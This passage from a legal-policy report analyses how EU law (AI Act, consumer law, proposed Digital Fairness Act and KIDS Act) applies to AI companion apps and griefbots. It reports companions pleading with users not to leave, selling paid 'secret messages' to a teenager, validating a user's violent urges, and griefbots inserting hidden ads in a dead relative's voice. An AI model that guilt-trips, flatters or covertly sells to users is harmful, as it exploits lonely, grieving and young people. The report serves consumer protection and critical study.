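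The headline result, up to fourteen times more engagement, applies only to the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the conversation, and the needy plea added 26. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

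All the participants were adults who had used the companion for 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot show how a plea affects people after months of daily contact. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive, so companies whose apps plead with users may lose customers.

### Relief from loneliness

The same research group has also found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In that work, 314 participants talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. The finding is more credible because it comes from researchers who criticise the industry. But the study lasted only a week and used a laboratory chatbot, not an app that charges for affection. The result makes it plausible that Replika comforts lonely people, but does not show whether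 the comfort lasts.

For the law, this means that attachment to a companion is not in itself a harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful test, which compares the user's situation with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man may be better off with Replika than with nobody and still be worse off than with an app that doesn't press him to keep talking when he wants to go to bed. Flourish's record suggests that such an app is possible. Taking a companion away can also hurt users. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions resembling grief.

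### Six weeks with three invented users

Students at Sciences Po in Paris worked with BEUC on a longer test, published in 2026. Over six weeks, they played three vulnerable users in unscripted sessions of about half an hour. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who described an abusive relationship, talked to a "therapist" on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot.

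Replika's companion began flirting unprompted, even in the free "friend" mode, and proposed dates. The app offered subscriptions at emotionally or sexually intense moments. When Mark said he sometimes wanted to beat women, the companion validated his feelings, but it sent helpline numbers when he mentioned suicide. Maya's "therapist" promised confidentiality and did not change its approach when she said a child was in danger. Character.AI emailed her to invite her back after a period of inactivity. My AI refused romantic talk with Anna and referred her to trusted adults, though it sometimes ended conversations abruptly.

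Each app was tested with only one invented user, so the differences between the apps may partly reflect differences between the users. The only minor was on the most cautious app, so the test does not show how Character.AI treats children. Most of the allegations about its treatment of children come from American lawsuits. Megan Garcia filed the first in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had fallen in love with a character, died by suicide. She and other families who sued later allege sexual conversations with minors, isolation from friends and family, and design that creates dependence.

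### A plea and a subscription: the 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old girl has talked to the same companion app every evening for four months. At eleven one night, she writes that she is going to bed. The app replies that it exists only for her and is afraid of being alone. It then sends a blurred "secret message", which she can open by subscribing for €15 a month. She subscribes and keeps chatting until one in the morning.

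Her age is a listed ground under the exploitation ban, but an authority must also show that the app exploits it. The company will answer that every user gets the same plea and that its terms exclude children. That answer depends on how well the company checks age. In the BEUC tests, Character.AI and My AI rejected an under-age user and then accepted the same email address with a different age. Both also carried on when a tester later claimed to be younger. A company whose check is this easy to get around can foresee that 14-year-olds will use its product. The authority could add that the plea makes use of teenagers' weaker impulse control.

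Distortion of behaviour is easier to show than significant harm, since she stayed and paid after saying she was leaving. Losing €15 and some sleep on one night is not significant harm, even for a child. Months of lost sleep, falling grades and abandoned friendships could be, and self-harm certainly would be. The authority would have to link these harms to the app with little research to rely on. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots is limited, and the goodbye experiments involved only adults.

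### The same evening for a lonely adult

Suppose the user is a 45-year-old man who lives alone and has no close friends. An authority that follows the Guidelines cannot apply the exploitation ban on the basis of his loneliness. It must instead use the manipulation ban, which requires it to identify a forbidden technique.

The plea is a good candidate for a purposefully manipulative technique. It comes just after the man has said he wants to leave, and it works through guilt or curiosity instead of giving him a reason to stay. It is no defence for the company that the model learned this from its training data. Deception is a weaker ground. The companion does not fear being alone, but the man knows that it is software, and the app tells him so. The authority must then show that the plea appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. In the goodbye experiments, people stayed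 while repeating that they wanted to go, which supports a finding of impairment, but an average delay of 26 seconds is weak evidence for it.

Paragraph 88 of the Guidelines describes a companion app whose human-like features make users emotionally dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, which may lead them to harm themselves or others. From this and a contrasting example, BEUC infers that a companion app that manipulates people without making them dependent or addicted falls below the threshold for the ban. BEUC objects that the law then permits manipulation up to a point, and that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. It wants psychological harm to count even when it is not linked to physical injury.

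The objection goes too far as a reading of the law. The Guidelines recognise psychological harm as a distinct type and accept that it may accumulate, so four months of worsening sleep and withdrawal can count together even if no single evening would. The objection is more convincing as a prediction about enforcement. An authority that wants a safe case will look for one that resembles paragraph 88, which refers to suicide or violence. It will also need months of usage records and some way to separate the app's effect from the man's existing loneliness, which the app may have eased.

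### What consumer law adds

The UCPD requires only a likely effect on a transactional decision, such as subscribing, not significant harm. For the 14-year-old, the offer may also fall under the annex's ban on directly urging children to buy. An invitation to pay to read a message is close to that, though the company could argue that it merely displayed a price.

If the companion had only begged the man to stay, with nothing for sale, it would be less clear whether staying was a "transactional decision" under the Directive. The definition does not mention using a product, but in its 2021 guidance the European Commission interprets it broadly to include continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed. That makes sense where the company earns more from advertising or in-app purchases the longer people stay. It is less obvious for a subscriber who has already paid a fixed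 price and sees no advertisements, and the guidance does not bind courts.

Pleas not to cancel don't raise this difficulty, because ending a subscription is a transactional decision on any reading. Rauh and colleagues told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika's companion asked why they wanted to cancel. Nomi's wrote that it valued their friendship and "would miss you deeply". These were single replies, but a company that routinely sends such messages is trying to influence a decision the Directive protects.

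The authority would also have to choose which kind of consumer to judge the practice by. BEUC thinks companion companies target loneliness and would treat minors, people with mental health problems and groups that face discrimination as vulnerable consumers. The authority may not need the exception for vulnerable consumers, because the goodbye tactics delayed ordinary adults, and *Compass Banca* allows an authority to argue that a practice would distort even a careful person's choice. The experiment measured time, messages and words but not purchases, so evidence about spending is missing.

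### Vulnerability that grows with the relationship

Some users are neither young nor lonely when they sign up but become easier to influence because of the relationship itself. Knox and colleagues point out that a relationship with a companion has no natural end, such as a move or a death, so the user has to end it. Replika users have described guilt at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and one stopped talking to the companion for a day out of worry about what would happen to it without its user. These are anecdotes, and the paper presents its causal claims as hypotheses. Still, the anecdotes suggest why guilt, which had no measurable effect on strangers in the goodbye experiment, might matter after four months with a companion.

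If attachment makes users vulnerable, how a chatbot treats attached users matters. Chu, Wu and colleagues analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026). They sorted users' messages by the kind of distress, need or belief expressed, and estimated how likely each system was to respond with advice, questions, warmth, agreement or pushback. When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, Character.AI had no dominant response, and GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. Replika gave more advice about outside troubles to users with a strong bond than to those with a weak one.

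That comparison is exploratory. The Replika material consists of 47 donated conversations, only 12 of them from weakly attached users. Not all the results suggest exploitation, since Replika agreed less often with the beliefs of users at high psychological risk. The researchers could follow only GPT-4.1 over time. Over four weekly conversations, it became less likely to ask a follow-up question about a user's inner distress, by about eight percentage points a week, and more likely to set limits or refer people elsewhere. So a system's behaviour can change during a relationship, but no comparable measurement exists for a commercial companion.

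The exploitation ban could cover acquired dependence only if a court went against the Guidelines and accepted it as a "specific social situation". The UCPD is more flexible. If a company sends paid "secret messages" only to users above a certain level, it directs the practice at a group defined by its own records. A court could then judge the offer by its effect on the average member of that group, who is by design attached to the companion. The court could not apply this test if the company sent everyone the same message.

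### The Italian fine

The main European enforcement case relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, rather than on any of these rules. In May 2025 the Italian data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka. According to BEUC, the authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages sufficiently.

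An authority can establish such breaches largely from documents and the sign-up process, without proving that anyone became dependent or changed their behaviour. The case therefore settled nothing about emotional manipulation, but it may still have helped children. In the BEUC tests some months later, Replika had the strictest age check of the three apps. It blocked the email address of a user who gave an age under 18, and clearing the browser's data did not lift the block. The tests cannot show whether the fine led to this check. Rauh and colleagues found similar privacy problems in the other four apps they examined.

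### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that deals directly with companion apps. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* ("EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. For chatbots, it would regulate design instead.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the central provision, Article 14, which applies to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Providers must avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They must assess risks before release and, unless they are small businesses, monitor risks afterwards. Social networks and games may not switch on a built-in companion automatically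 or display it prominently.

In the 14-year-old's case, an authority would have to show that the app's design was likely to create dependence. It would no longer have to prove that the app exploited her age or that she suffered significant harm. The proposal leaves the concept of dependence unclear. Roeingh asks where a comforting habit ends and dependence begins, and notes that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. A chatbot can also seem like a friend because its training made it warm and agreeable, but Article 14 does not expressly address training. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14, as Roeingh describes it, is narrower than her statement suggests, because it allows companionship that is not likely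 to create dependence.

Article 14 also bars these systems from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The aim is to stop them from accumulating sensitive information and reinforcing harmful patterns. Roeingh objects that memory can also protect a child, because a chatbot that cannot use last night's mention of suicide may miss a warning today. The safety exception allows such use in principle, but a provider must then keep the conversation and decide which parts of it matter for safety. The limit also would not stop apps from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye. In the goodbye study, the apps did this after four exchanges, in new accounts or fresh conversations.

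The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports bringing companion and general chatbots under one framework, but calls for clearly defined and independently verified protections. A definition of dependence could start with conduct that a provider can test for, such as a chatbot pleading with a child not to leave or discouraging contact with friends.

Article 14 would not help the lonely 45-year-old, because it protects only minors. Goutbeek (2026), of the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, considers existing EU regulation of companions insufficient and proposes changing it through the planned DFA, which covers consumers of all ages.

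## Griefbots and bereaved users

A griefbot imitates a particular dead person in conversation. Its user was attached to that person long before signing up, whereas users of a companion app grow attached to the character afterwards. The company also usually knows that its customer has lost someone, which matters for several of the legal tests.

### How companies make and sell griefbots

Project December charges a small fee for a text conversation with a simulated person. The customer supplies a description and sample messages, and a language model writes the replies. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recounts how Joshua Barbeau used it to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from old texts and Facebook messages. There is no public record that she had agreed to this.

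Other companies collect material while the person is alive. HereAfter AI records people's stories so that relatives can later ask questions and hear answers in the recorded voice. Eternos also generates new answers. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases for its voice synthesis and told the company about his life and views. His wife was unsure whether she would use the result.

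Many mourners don't need a specialised product, because they can tell an ordinary chatbot whom to imitate. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 users in China, 17 of whom used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance.

Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 memorial, griefbot and related products. The pages usually explained clearly how to create a simulation but not how to leave the service. Of the 53 products for remembering dead people, 45 gave little clear information about deleting or exporting the material. Many of the 93 promised comfort or healing, and 40 of these did not mention where to get help in a crisis. The pages were mainly in English, and one researcher did most of the coding. Because the audit covered only public pages, it shows what a customer can find out before signing up but not how the services operate.

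*Security and privacy implications of AI-mediated grief* (Ali and Weiss, TU Wien, 2026) evaluated Replika, Eternos and HereAfter AI using STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats. The evaluation relied on the companies' legal documents and product descriptions, and did not measure effects on mourners. All three services had weak identity checks, which make impersonation easier, and were unclear about sharing data with third parties. Their broad terms of service also left customers uncertain whether the service would remain available.

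### What is known about the effects

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, asked 16 bereaved adults to chat with two simulations of the same dead person for about 20 minutes each. One simulation spoke as that person and the other about them. A researcher passed messages to GPT-4 and checked its replies. Most participants were positive, and one described getting "the closure I needed so bad". They often preferred the simulation that spoke as the dead person, but several feared becoming dependent on it. Only two had been bereaved for less than a year, so the study shows little about the first months of grief.

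Li and Lan's interviewees had used their griefbots for between one month and two years. Most reported relief, and some valued being able to talk without tiring their friends. One woman used a simulation of her grandmother to work through guilt about having wished for an end to her grandmother's suffering. Others noticed their memories changing. A simulated grandmother told one participant a story about a scarf on a windy day, and the participant could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the bot had invented it. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) connects this case with "mnemonic distortion", the philosopher Helena Ward's term for such effects on memory.

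Li and Lan recruited participants on social media, where people who like the technology may be easier to find. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* also reports that people expect comfort from griefbots, but it does not measure whether they receive it. None of these studies compared griefbot users with similar mourners who did not use one, or followed newly bereaved people over time. The studies make it plausible that griefbots give short-term comfort, but they do not show whether griefbots shorten grief, prolong it or make no difference.

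### Two scenarios

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes a fictional app called MaNana. Bianca, who is 35, uploads messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She cannot afford the €50 monthly subscription, so she accepts a free version with occasional advertisements in the bot's speech and texts. One evening she calls the bot while making carbonara from Laura's recipe, and it advises her to order the dish from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura's memory. She can delete her account but not the bot.

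Suppose a widower pays €30 a month for a bot that speaks in his wife's voice. She died five months ago, and he told the company the date of her death when he signed up. When he opens the cancellation page, a voice message plays: "Please don't make me leave you again." He keeps the subscription for another six months, which costs him €180.

### Are mourners a "clearly identifiable group"?

Mourners are easier to identify than credulous people because the company may have the date of death on file. But under Article 5(3) UCPD, their vulnerability must also stem from infirmity, age or credulity. Ondrejová reads the provision broadly and places the bereaved under infirmity or credulity, and the Czech ruling on people arranging funerals supports treating their judgment as impaired. Those people, however, had to buy something unfamiliar within days of a death, whereas Bianca, in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's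 scenario, chose an app seven years later and is no longer grieving.

"The bereaved" is therefore too broad a group. Manning and colleagues' participants included people who had lost someone more than 20 years earlier. An authority would do better to define the group more narrowly, for example as customers whose partner died within the past year, which would include the widower but not Bianca.

The authority can often avoid this problem when a product is sold specifically to mourners. Because the company directs its practices at people who have lost someone, a court can use the target-group test and consider the average customer. Article 5(3) matters more for general-purpose chatbots, which have no such target group.

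Even under the target-group test, Bianca's case is uncertain. The authority must show that the advertisement would be likely to lead the average MaNana user to make a different transactional decision, such as ordering a meal. Advice in a grandmother's accent may persuade people more than a banner would, but it repelled Bianca. A better argument is that the advertisement hides its commercial purpose, which Article 7 UCPD treats as misleading if it is likely to affect such a decision. Bianca agreed to advertisements in general, but she cannot tell from a remark in Laura's voice that somebody paid for it. A clear label would largely answer this complaint, but it would not protect Laura's dignity, which the Directive does not cover because it protects consumers' economic interests.

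### Exploiting a misfortune

Article 8 UCPD prohibits aggressive practices, in which a trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change a transactional decision. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

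Article 9 lists factors that a court must consider. One of them, in point (c), is whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune or circumstance to influence the consumer's decision about the product. The misfortune or circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, and the trader must have known of it. Point (c) is not a separate ban, so an authority must still prove the rest of Article 8.

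The widower's case fits these rules well. His wife's death is a grave misfortune, and the company knows when it happened. The company also has power over him because it controls his only access to the simulated voice. Cancelling is a transactional decision, and the voice message pressures him just as he is making it.

The company might reply that the bot merely said what his wife would have said. That defence has some force if the model produces a plea unprompted during an ordinary conversation, because Article 9(c) concerns exploitation aimed at influencing a decision. It fails if the company built the message into the cancellation page. The authority must still show that the message significantly impaired his freedom of choice. The goodbye experiments with companion apps provide only limited evidence of this because they did not measure spending.

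Bianca's case does not fit, because a single suggestion about dinner is hardly pressure and her loss no longer impairs her judgment. The result could be different if Laura had died three weeks earlier and the bot had repeatedly recommended an expensive memorial package.

Persistent messages from a griefbot may fall under the UCPD's annex, which bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by email. In another scenario by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, a dying father secretly commissions a bot of himself through a service called Stay, which charges his children a monthly subscription. His son Simon ignores the invitation and receives a stream of reminders, including emails from the bot. If the ban applies, an authority would not have to prove that grief had impaired Simon's judgment.

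### The AI Act's two bans

The exploitation ban does not list bereavement as a vulnerability, and the Guidelines' exclusion of "grievances or loneliness" makes it hard to treat grief as a specific social situation. The widower, unlike Bianca, could argue that his situation is "specific" because the Guidelines connect that word with legal status, and widowhood is a legal status. But social or economic disadvantage is also a criterion, and not every widower is disadvantaged. Some mourners could rely on disability instead, for example if they have a grief disorder that causes long-term impairment.

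The ban protects bereaved children because of their age. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska describe an eight-year-old whose simulated mother starts talking about meeting him in person. An authority could argue that the bot exploits a young child's limited understanding of death, but it would still have to prove that the bot caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to do so.

For most bereaved adults, an authority would have to use the manipulation ban. A plea in a dead wife's voice could be a purposefully manipulative technique even though the widower knows how the company made it. He also knows that she is dead, so the company has not deceived him about that, but his knowledge does not make the plea harmless. The woman who had sought her simulated grandmother's forgiveness said, "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better." In Manning and colleagues' study, some participants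 began calling the bot "grandma" or "grandpa" immediately after it had introduced itself as speaking about that person.

A griefbot can also deceive a user who knows the person is dead. It might invent a shared memory, present a paid recommendation as family advice or falsely claim that it will suffer if the user leaves. A clear AI label does not show whether a particular sentence comes from a recording or is the model's guess. Shi and DiFranzo found little clear information on this point for 44 of the 93 products.

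The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle under both bans. An unwanted food order would not be enough, nor would a loss of €180 for most people. Severe depression or months of withdrawal from other people could be enough, but the studies of griefbots do not show how often these occur or whether the bots cause them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one reading of the Act would cover the Belgian "Eliza" case, in which a man died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. In most disputes over griefbots, the harm will be much less visible.

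### What the proposed DFA would change

The DFA would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The regulation carries over the UCPD's general clause and its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, according to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The vulnerability test would change, however. The new Article 5(3), quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability" and keep age and credulity. It would also add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, a phrase the blog traces to Article 9(c) UCPD.

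A recent bereavement could clearly qualify, so a court would no longer have to describe a mourner as infirm or credulous. The change would also make bereavement relevant outside cases of aggressive selling. Article 9(c) applies only if the trader knows about the misfortune and exploits it. Under Article 5(3), if its other conditions stay the same, it would be enough that the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on a group of mourners. That would help most against general-purpose chatbots, whose makers may not know which users are bereaved.

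Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" could narrow the test in one respect. A few weeks of acute depression might count as a mental infirmity, but EU law usually reserves "disability" for long-term impairments. Someone with short-term depression would have to rely on the new ground and show that the circumstance was grave enough.

Authorities would still have to prove that the loss impairs judgment. They would also have to prove that the group is clearly identifiable and that the practice is likely to distort its economic behaviour, if those conditions carry over. The widower's case would become easier, but Bianca's would hardly change.

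The proposal's design rules may help the widower more. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and any breach would automatically be unfair, so an authority could challenge the message on the cancellation page without first showing that mourners are vulnerable. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalised prices for people the trader knows with reasonable certainty are vulnerable, for instance if a griefbot company charged the newly widowed more.

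Advertising is the largest omission. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. But Article 12 of the proposal covers profiling-based advertisements only if the trader is reasonably certain of addressing a minor, or uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Data about bereavement does not in itself fall into that category. A company could therefore still target griefbot advertisements at people who had searched for funeral directors, unless an authority proved that the particular practice was unfair.

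### Reactions to the proposal

The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the DFA. Early commentators have concentrated on other parts of it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, analyse the proposal's scope, legal form and enforcement, and its treatment of dark patterns and addictive design. They see significant advances but want clearer drafting. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new bans on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, but objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. That criticism applies to griefbots too, since a user in the first weeks of grief is poorly placed to search for settings and compare terms.

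The dispute over vulnerability began before publication. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for an updated definition of the average consumer. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, accepted that vulnerable consumers need special attention but presented the task as one of balance. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, warned that protection by categories such as age or health would overlap with existing rules on personal data and online platforms. This warning applies less to grief, because those rules do not list it as a category of sensitive data.

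### Protection and paternalism

Nearly everyone loses someone, and most mourners go on making sensible decisions. Treating them all as vulnerable could be inaccurate and insulting. Li and Lan's interviewees were widely aware of the risk of dependence, and some deliberately limited their use. Manning and colleagues found that participants generally worried about other people becoming dependent, not about themselves. Lawmakers can likewise assume that other people are more vulnerable than they are themselves. Shi and DiFranzo also cite a warning against designing grief technology around one model of "normal" grief. A court would make a similar mistake if it decided how long a widower should mourn.

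*AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age.'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey finding that most Canadians would not turn to a griefbot after losing a partner. Those who do are making an unusual choice and may have thought carefully about it. But someone who carefully decides to subscribe does not thereby consent to everything that follows. The widower chose to hear his wife's voice, but he did not agree to let the company use it against him when he tried to leave.

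The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann, author of *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, is concerned with users' autonomy as well as their well-being. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska report that she sees a threat to autonomy when a company covertly uses a loved one's image to influence what users buy. Preventing this protects the mourner's own choice, so it is not paternalistic. Lindemann's proposal to regulate griefbots as medical devices is more intrusive, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider it too narrow and too restrictive. They would leave the product available to adults, with clear warnings about its risks and a dignified way to retire a bot.

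The proposed vulnerability test is closer to their approach. It would not stop anyone from buying a griefbot, and would change only the perspective from which a court judges the seller's conduct. Paternalism would become a danger if companies responded by refusing to serve recently bereaved customers or questioning them about their mental state. Courts can reduce that risk by concentrating on the practice, such as a plea on a cancellation page or an unmarked advertisement in a grandmother's voice. They could then use the date of death to assess how the practice was likely to affect a customer, without deciding whether that customer was fit to buy the product.
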